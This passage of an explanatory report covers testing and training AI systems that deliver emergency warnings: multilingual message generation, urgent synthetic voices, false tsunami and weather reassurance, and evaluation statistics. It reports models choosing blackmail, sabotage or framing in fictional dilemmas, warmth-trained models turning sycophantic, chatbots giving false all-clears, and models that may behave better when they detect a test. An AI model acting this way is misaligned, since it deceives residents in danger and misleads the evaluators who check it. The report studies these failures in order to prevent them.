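*CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) extended the work to Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. Native speakers translated the 1,000 expert-reviewed messages, adapting them to sound natural and replacing 911 with the European emergency number, 112. The researchers then fine-tuned one Llama model on all five languages together, with and without the official safety advice in the prompt.

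The fine-tuned model's messages were closer to the human versions than the untrained model's in every language. At the best-scoring setting, with no advice in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the average BLEU score from 0.056 to 0.177. The untrained model's messages averaged 173 characters, compared with 304 for the human versions.

That setting is the *temperature*, which controls how random each word choice is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. For each language, one native speaker chose among messages written at temperatures of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, without knowing which temperature had produced each one.

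| Language | Chose 0.2, no advice in prompt | Chose 0.2, advice in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Italian | 29 of 50 | 27 of 49 |
| German | 24 of 49 | 26 of 50 |
| Greek | 37 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Bulgarian | 29 of 50 | 25 of 37 |

The lowest temperature came first in all ten comparisons, although it beat 0.4 by only two votes in Greek with the advice. The study had only one judge per language, so it can't measure how much speakers of the same language would disagree. Still, low randomness is a sensible default for emergency messages, since an official who has tested one version can expect the next to be similar.

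For the Bulgarian version with the advice, the judge rejected all three candidates for 13 of the 50 events because of errors in the text. The automatic scores did not reflect this problem. They were close to the scores for the version without the advice, for which the judge could always pick a message. A county that relied on such scores might send out warnings with serious errors in a language that nobody on duty can read.

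The researchers asked the judges which message was more natural, grammatical and suited to the task, but they didn't measure tone, and nobody checked whether a Greek warning sounded as urgent as the English one. The only evidence about tone comes from optional comments and is mixed. The Greek judge liked some messages from the version without the advice for their calmer tone, but preferred the version with the advice overall, partly because it conveyed urgency better. The translations come from CrisiText's good messages, so the training data in the four added languages probably have the same bias toward calm.

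### An urgent synthetic voice

The project at Hosei University in Tokyo tried to teach a model to speak warnings in both an urgent style and a calmer one. Yokota recorded a male student reading short warnings. The student imitated NHK's tsunami warning in 169 clips (about 15 minutes in total) and its calmer earthquake bulletin in another 200 (about 20 minutes).

The speech model summarizes the sound of each recording as a *style vector*, a list of numbers that reflects qualities such as tension and rhythm. It takes the average of all the recordings as the neutral style. To set the urgency of a new sentence, the user chooses a weight, w:

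new style = neutral + w × (urgent − neutral)

Suppose one number in the list is 10 in the neutral style and 14 in the urgent one. A weight of 0.5 gives 12, halfway between them, and a weight of 1.5 gives 16, which exaggerates the urgency. In principle, a county could record one speaker and assign a different weight to each of its levels.

This should sound more natural than just raising the pitch and speed. Yokota describes an earlier system by Harada and colleagues in which listeners found that both changes made synthetic speech sound more urgent, but the higher pitch also caused audio faults that made the words harder to understand. The Hosei voice instead copied the urgent speaker's habit of keeping his pitch high to the end of the sentence, where it normally falls in Japanese. The urgent style had 1.59 times the accent energy of the calmer one, which would just pass the county's tentative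 minimum of 1.5.

To check the results, Yokota trained a classifier to sort recordings by urgency, using NHK's tsunami warning (high), its earthquake bulletin (low) and ordinary reading aloud (neither).

| Recordings | Judged high | Judged low | Judged neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, urgent | 89 | 10 | 1 |
| Synthetic, urgent | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Student, low urgency | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Synthetic, low urgency | 1 | 6 | 93 |

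The urgent style worked well by this test. The low-urgency style mostly failed because of the recordings. Yokota had asked the student to speak calmly, as if reading the news, but the classifier labeled the recordings as ordinary reading, and the software reproduced that style. This failure wouldn't matter much to a county that wants an ordinary voice for its two lower levels.

The paper's abstract gives different figures. It reports that the classifier judged 84% of the synthetic urgent speech and 88% of the recorded urgent speech to be highly urgent, and all of the low-urgency speech to be low. The first two figures differ only moderately from those in the table, but the last contradicts it. Yokota doesn't explain the difference. The tables are probably more accurate, since the paper's discussion relies on them.

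The classifier is also a weak substitute for human listeners. It averages the sound of each recording over time, which discards most of the rise and fall in pitch that conveyed urgency in the Japanese listening tests. It may partly have learned to tell NHK's studio recordings from others. Yokota didn't test any listeners, so we don't know whether people would find the voice urgent, believe it or understand it. The tests compared only the two styles, so there is no evidence yet that changing the weight produces useful levels in between.

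The training data also limit the voice in other ways. The student spoke fast in his urgent recordings, so the model's urgent speech is fast too. Older listeners in other tests missed key facts when speech was fast, so a county should record someone who can sound urgent at a normal pace. The model also can't produce a style that is missing from its training recordings, so a mayor who provides the town's voice would have to record acted urgent speech before an emergency.

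### Side effects of training for warmth

Developers of chat assistants often want a kind tone more than an urgent one. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested what else changes when a model is trained to be kind. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models factual and medical questions.

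*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that models trained to be warm made more mistakes, especially when the user was sad or wrong. The figures below come from the version published in *Nature*.

| What the user's message included | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
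| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was below that range.)

The example closest to an emergency comes from an Oxford Internet Institute project page (2026). When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

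Warmth itself probably caused the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, emotionally neutral style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Asking for warmth in the prompt, without training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

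In the river town, an exhausted resident might tell the assistant, "I can't face this. I'm sure the water won't come this far." A model that has learned to agree with sad people could falsely reassure this resident. But the researchers tested sadness, anger and happiness, not fear, which is the most likely emotion in a flood. Of the three, only sadness clearly made the problem worse. The models they tested also date from 2024, and companies may now train for warmth in ways that avoid some of these errors.

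Later work suggests that the training examples matter as much as the goal. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into producing harmful content, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change in how often their models refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the dispute. Training on these conversations reduced this vulnerability in four models.

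Their experiments concern safety, but the idea could also help with factual accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. An example for the exhausted resident might be: "That sounds exhausting. But the county expects water on your street by 4 a.m., so please leave now. The road to the high school is dry." The reply acknowledges how the resident feels, then corrects the mistake.

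### Teaching the reasons for a tone

Even a good set of training examples can't cover every emergency. A model trained on many urgent flood warnings might learn to use capitals for floods without learning that the warnings used them because little time was left. It could then write in capitals about a flood expected next week, or write mildly about a dam that is failing now.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem at Anthropic and tried several kinds of training. They tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time.

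| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and the reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, but more of them | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

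The last row is the most striking because its training examples differed so much from the test. In them, the model helped a user think through a problem instead of facing one itself, yet it did as well on the test with much less training text. It also did better in broader checks of its behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on the broader checks, so the score made the model look safer than it was.

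The quality of the explanations mattered too. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training.

A county could try the same approach with tone. In some training examples, an officer would ask the AI which level to use, and the AI would explain its answer: "People could die, the flood is more likely than not, and a slow household needs over an hour to leave, so I recommend the strongest call." Others would explain why a minor flood doesn't justify the strongest call. The county should then test the model on a hazard missing from the training data, such as a chemical leak, because a model that had only memorized how flood alerts sound might still score well on more floods.

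This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is indirect because it comes from work on behavior such as blackmail, which is a matter of right and wrong. The right tone for an emergency message depends on how likely the danger is and how many minutes people have to act. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested mainly small and mid-sized Claude models.

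The evidence is mixed for another of their methods, training on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs. They found that its benefits survived later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and that neither good nor bad documents made much difference in realistic tests. The two companies used different documents and models, which may explain the disagreement. A county would do better to start with worked examples of advice about real decisions than with stories about an AI that always finds the right tone.

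## Testing an AI speaker before and during use

Training can give a model the tone the county wants, but the county must also check whether that tone fits the facts during a real emergency. On July 29, 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, X's chatbot Grok told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe." According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), officials had issued the warning at 2:43 p.m., and waves didn't reach the islands until the evening. Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #2* (2025) reports that the center downgraded the warning to an advisory at 10:38 p.m., more than seven hours after Grok's stated cancellation time. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) followed on July 30.

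Grok's answer was calm and gave a time and a reason, so its tone would have been suitable if the center really had canceled the warning. A tester who judged only the tone would have passed it, so a useful test has to compare each answer with the warnings in force at that moment. It also has to ask more than once, because four minutes after the false claim Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Other people reported similar errors in Google's AI-written search summaries. The tsunami did no major damage, and these reports don't show whether anyone stayed near the water because of a chatbot.

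### Replaying real weather alerts

During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, an assistant that couldn't see official alerts said there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two. That incident prompted *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026), which measured how often an assistant makes this kind of mistake.

For several days in October 2026, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts as they appeared and stored each one with the local weather at the time. Software could then give a model the same case repeatedly. The set had 117 cases. In 69 of them an alert was active, most often for a coastal hazard, a flood or poor air quality. Another 32 were American locations with no alert, and 16 were locations abroad that the Weather Service doesn't cover.

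Fadurudeen ran every case through five versions of Stormwise, a weather assistant that uses the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of them, the model names the main concern, rates its severity from "none" to "extreme" and lists what to do. The *production prompt* is the set of instructions in the released product.

| Version | Sees alerts? | Instructions | False reassurance during an alert | Alarm when there was no alert |
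|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released product | Yes | Production prompt | 0 of 66 | 0% |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% |
| Blind | No | Neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% |
| Blind, told to admit it | No | Neutral prompt, plus an instruction to say that it can't see alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% |
| Bare question | No | None | 0 of 69 | No rating |

The zero in the last row is not a success, because the model gave no guidance in any of the 69 cases. Given only the question of how to prepare in a named place, it asked what the user was preparing for. The released product has only 66 answers. Its other three calls failed, probably because the developer had set the length limit too low for complicated alerts, and those users would have received nothing.

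In its false reassurances, the model described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. It never said outright that there was no alert, so its answers would have misled a user mainly by implication, which is harder to notice than a false statement like Grok's.

Telling the blind model to say that it couldn't see the alerts didn't help. It said so in 12 of 69 answers, but 31 others still described calm or unthreatening conditions, compared with 26 without the instruction. That rise could easily be chance, so the instruction may not have done any harm. But a county whose alert feed has failed shouldn't rely on the model to explain the problem. It would be safer for the software to replace the model's answer with a fixed message, such as "I can't check the county's alerts right now. Listen to local radio, and leave if you see water rising."

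Access to the alerts ended the false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt the model still rated 87.5% of the 32 quiet days above "none". That figure overstates the problem, since 27 of the ratings were "minor" and one was "moderate". The blind model's fault was more serious, as it rated 15 of the same 32 cases "moderate".

The production prompt includes a sentence instructing the model to say so briefly if there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding only that sentence to the neutral prompt cut the alarms on quiet days from 28 of 32 to 10. But removing it from the production prompt produced only one alarm, so other parts of that prompt must also prevent alarms. The county should write a rule for quiet days and then test the whole prompt, since the effect of one sentence depends on the rest of the prompt.

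### Problems with the scoring and the sample

Fadurudeen was the only person to score the 342 answers to the alert cases, and had already built the assistant and entered it in a competition with prize money. Software hid which version had written each answer, but an answer that mentions a specific warning reveals the version.

The definition of failure also changed. On a first reading, Fadurudeen judged that 6 of the released product's 66 answers were falsely reassuring. On a second reading, Fadurudeen found that all six had named the hazard, and a new scoring scheme counted none of them as failures. Fadurudeen reports this openly and applied the scheme to every version. But under the new scheme, three of the product's answers still downplayed the alert. A county that cares about tone should count those as failures, raising the product's failure rate from zero to about 5%.

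An automatic check that searched the answers for telltale phrases did much worse than the human reader, missing 53 of the 57 false reassurances. In its results, false reassurance also fell from 21.7% to 5.8% when the blind model was told to admit its blind spot. A county that trusted this check would have adopted a fix that didn't work. A model judging the answers might do better than a phrase search, but people would have to check its judgments too, because the judges in the CrisiText project had instructions to favor calm.

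The cases also included no alerts that the Weather Service rated "extreme" and almost none for tornadoes, hurricanes or heat. The computer that recorded the alerts was in sleep mode 77% of the time, so the set is probably missing many short warnings, including the flash flood warnings that a river town needs most. The model received only each alert's headline and a few labels. Fadurudeen tested one model in one product and didn't score the advice, so an answer that acknowledged a flood could have passed even if it sent people to the wrong school.

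### How many clean answers would be enough

Fadurudeen gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.3% for zero failures in 69 answers, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of 5.3%. If an assistant gave ten million separate answers in an emergency, roughly one for each person who received Los Angeles County's mistaken alert, that rate would mean about 530,000 false reassurances.

To show that the failure rate is below some limit p, a tester can work out how many clean answers in a row would be surprising if the rate were really p. The chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the cases are independent. For a limit of 0.1% and a 5% chance of being fooled,

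0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n is about 3,000.

(This method is a little less strict than the one behind Fadurudeen's interval, and would put the limit for 69 clean answers at 4.2%.) If one answer fails, the county needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. Even then, a rate of 0.1% would allow 10,000 false reassurances in ten million answers.

The upper limit assumes independent cases, but Fadurudeen's 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate weather events, which raises the limit from 5.3% to about 6%. If the county tested 3,000 rewordings of one flood alert, it would learn mostly about how the model handles that flood. Failures will also cluster in use. Everyone near the river asks about the same flood, so a model that misreads that alert could mislead most of them, even if it handles 99.9% of other alerts well.

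Fadurudeen's 819 model calls cost about $7, so 3,000 would cost around $26 at the same rate. Reading the answers would be a much larger expense, because 3,000 answers at one minute each would take a person 50 hours. A second reader, needed to show that the scoring is consistent, would double that time. A large archive of past alerts, like the one CrisiText drew on, could supply enough events, but someone would have to add the weather at the time of each one.

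### Building a harder set of cases

A county could test its assistant in stages, first with replayed cases, then with translated versions, trials with listeners, drills and monitoring in use. For the replayed cases, the county can draw on mistakes that auditors have found in other chatbots.

Testers should vary the wording of their questions. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) describes a test of the public chatbot from Cal Fire, California's fire agency. The chatbot listed supplies when reporters asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but not when they asked about a "go bag". It also said that a fire was 50% contained, a figure six days old, when the true figure was 85%. It couldn't tell people about evacuation orders. Before launch, a team of about four had tested it with questions they expected the public to ask.

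Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told The Markup that an agency should decide how a chatbot must perform before it chooses a vendor, ideally using benchmarks from an independent party. This seems wise, since Bittle reports that hundreds of companies now market AI tools to emergency managers. A county that writes its test after seeing a demonstration may test for what the product already does well.

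Some test questions should contain a false premise. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports. The best chatbots chose the right answer out of five more than 90% of the time. But models that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored only 19% to 70% when a question included a subtle false premise. A frightened resident could easily ask, "Now that they've canceled the warning, can I go back for my dog?" when the warning is still in force. The right answer begins by correcting that mistake.

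Over 70% of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When they found the right one, they almost always read it correctly. The questions were about news, not disasters, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is consistent with Fadurudeen's and suggests connecting the assistant directly to the county's alerts instead of letting it search the web.

Similarly, *AI4Fire* (2026) found that letting models query a database of wildfire records raised their accuracy on questions about it from at most 16% to at least 88.5%. However, none of the main models' forecasts beat assuming that conditions would stay the same. The county's test should therefore include requests for a forecast, and the assistant should pass only if it repeats the official one.

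Testers should also try to misuse the system. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked voice assistants to read out false claims in the style of a radio report. ChatGPT's voice mode did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Alexa+ always declined. A county with a realistic synthetic voice should check that nobody can use it to announce a false all-clear.

The test has to use the product that residents will use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, recorded 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, including fake pictures from the war with Iran. OpenAI and Google objected that the testers had used developer channels instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the models were out of date. Google says its website debunked the same claims when it retested them, which gives its objection some support.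 Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

A replay can still mislead if the model detects the test from an old date, a tidy format or a made-up place such as River County, and answers more carefully than it would for a real resident. Testers can reduce this risk by updating the dates, copying the spelling and length of real questions, and sending the cases through the live system. They should also compare test answers with a sample of real ones. If the assistant downplays 1% of alerts in tests and 5% in use, the county should rely on the 5% figure, whatever the reason for the gap. A small gap is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, because real emergencies are rare and most of the sampled answers will come from quiet days.

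### Checking translated versions

Testers should then run the same cases in every language the county uses. An evacuation message or a conversation with a frightened person is much less predictable than the weather reports that computers have translated successfully for decades. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) gives the example of Météo, which translated Canadian forecasts between English and French from 1977 to 2001. Forecasts suited it because they use a small, fixed vocabulary.

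*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives testers a strong reason not to use a model to rate how urgent each translation sounds. Ticona and Anastasopoulos translated 100 crisis scenarios into 29 languages and asked people and models to judge how urgent each one was. People's judgments stayed consistent across languages, but the models' ratings of the same scenario varied widely, sometimes from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". If a model rates a Vietnamese warning as milder than the English one, the translation may be too mild, or the model may rate urgency differently in Vietnamese.

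If the assistant adjusts its tone to how urgent a resident's message seems, two neighbors who describe the same water under the door in different languages could get replies that differ in urgency. The assistant should base its urgency on the county's alert, and testers should send the same plea for help in every language to see whether the instruction changes.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) argues that what matters in the field is whether people understand the translated information. Similarity scores such as BLEU and COMET can't establish on their own whether a translation is good enough. For each language, the county could ask several native speakers who haven't seen the English version to read the translation and say where they would go, by when, and how urgent the message sounds. People who agree to review translations tend to read well, so this test will probably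 miss problems for residents who read poorly or speak a regional dialect.

### Trials with listeners

A listening trial checks whether people can hear a message, which reading it on a screen doesn't show. The trial should use the phones and loudspeakers that will carry the message, with traffic noise and an echo, and should include people in their eighties and people with hearing loss. Listeners should repeat the place, the time and any "not" in the instruction, then rate how urgent the voice sounds.

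About 20 people per age group would probably reveal a serious problem, such as a street name that half of them mishear. Finding out whether a more urgent tone gets more people to leave takes many more. Suppose 60% would leave after the ordinary version and 63% after the urgent one. In a town of 5,000, the difference would be 150 people. The number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.03²,

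which is about 4,100. The 7.85 reflects a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is. Because the gap is squared, small effects are expensive to detect. An improvement to 65%, like the one in the earlier example of 1,000 households, would take about 1,500 people per group.

A county could reach 8,200 people online, perhaps by sharing the cost with others, but it would measure only whether people say they would comply, and they would know that no flood was coming.

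### Drills

A drill comes closer to real behavior, and it tests the staff as well as the message. At 2 a.m., the duty officer has to enter the four facts, reach a second person to approve the strongest call, and notice if the draft names the wrong road. The organizers could plant an error to see whether anyone catches it, cut off the alert feed, or stop the translations, as happened when the Weather Service stopped translating its emergency warnings in April 2025.

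Public drills are a poor way to compare tones. The county has to tell people the message is an exercise, which removes much of the fear an urgent tone is meant to convey. Few counties could find the 4,100 people needed per group, and phone alerts go to whole areas, so organizers would have to compare neighborhoods instead of individuals. Neighbors influence each other, so each extra person on a street adds less information. With groups of 50 neighbors and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the test would need roughly twice as many people, about 8,200 per group. An app that can send different wording to randomly chosen users, as the Swiss experiment with wind warnings did, avoids this problem, but only for people who have installed it.

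Exercises can also cause false alarms, as the one in Hawaii did in 2018, so the drill should run on a system that can't send live alerts. The assistant needs to recognize test messages too. Ten tsunami cases in an early version of Fadurudeen's set were Weather Service tests, which Fadurudeen noticed only because Claude identified one of them. Stormwise doesn't check the label that marks a message as a test, so it could present one to a user as a real warning. The county should confirm that its assistant ignores test alerts, then run a separate, closed drill in which the assistant treats the alert as real.

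### Monitoring and correcting live answers

Once residents are using the assistant, someone has to read its answers during the emergency as well as afterward. If 1% of 10,000 replies are falsely reassuring, an official who reads a dozen at random has an 11% chance of seeing one. Reading 300 raises the chance to 95%. At 30 seconds a reply, three people could do that in under an hour, but the river town has only two hours.

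Software can help by checking every reply against the county's current order. If the county has told everyone east of Mill Road to leave, it could hold back any reply to those residents that omits this instruction and send the official text instead. The check will miss a reply that includes the instruction and then undermines it, such as "The county says to leave now, but many people are waiting to see." Officials should look for replies like that in their sample.

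Corrections have to be fast and reach the right people. Beaty notes that half of the engagement with a viral post can come within two hours, and proposes that social media platforms notify accounts that have already seen a false claim. A chat assistant could do this more precisely, because the operator can find out who received the wrong answer. A correction for the river town might read:

> River County: Our assistant told you at 1:40 a.m. that the flood warning had ended. That was wrong. Leave now for the high school on Hill Street.

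This works only if the operator keeps a record of the replies and can send messages to people who have closed the chat. Before the flood season, the county should settle both points with its supplier and agree on how long to keep what people wrote.

Someone should then ask the assistant the same question again, because a chatbot may not use a published correction. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, several chatbots gave correct answers, but others repeated the error. Grok fixed a mistake about New York's mayor but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor. A company can also change the model behind an assistant at any time. The county should rerun the replayed cases after every change it knows about, and once a month to check for changes it doesn't know about. It should hold some cases back so that nobody can tune the system to pass them.
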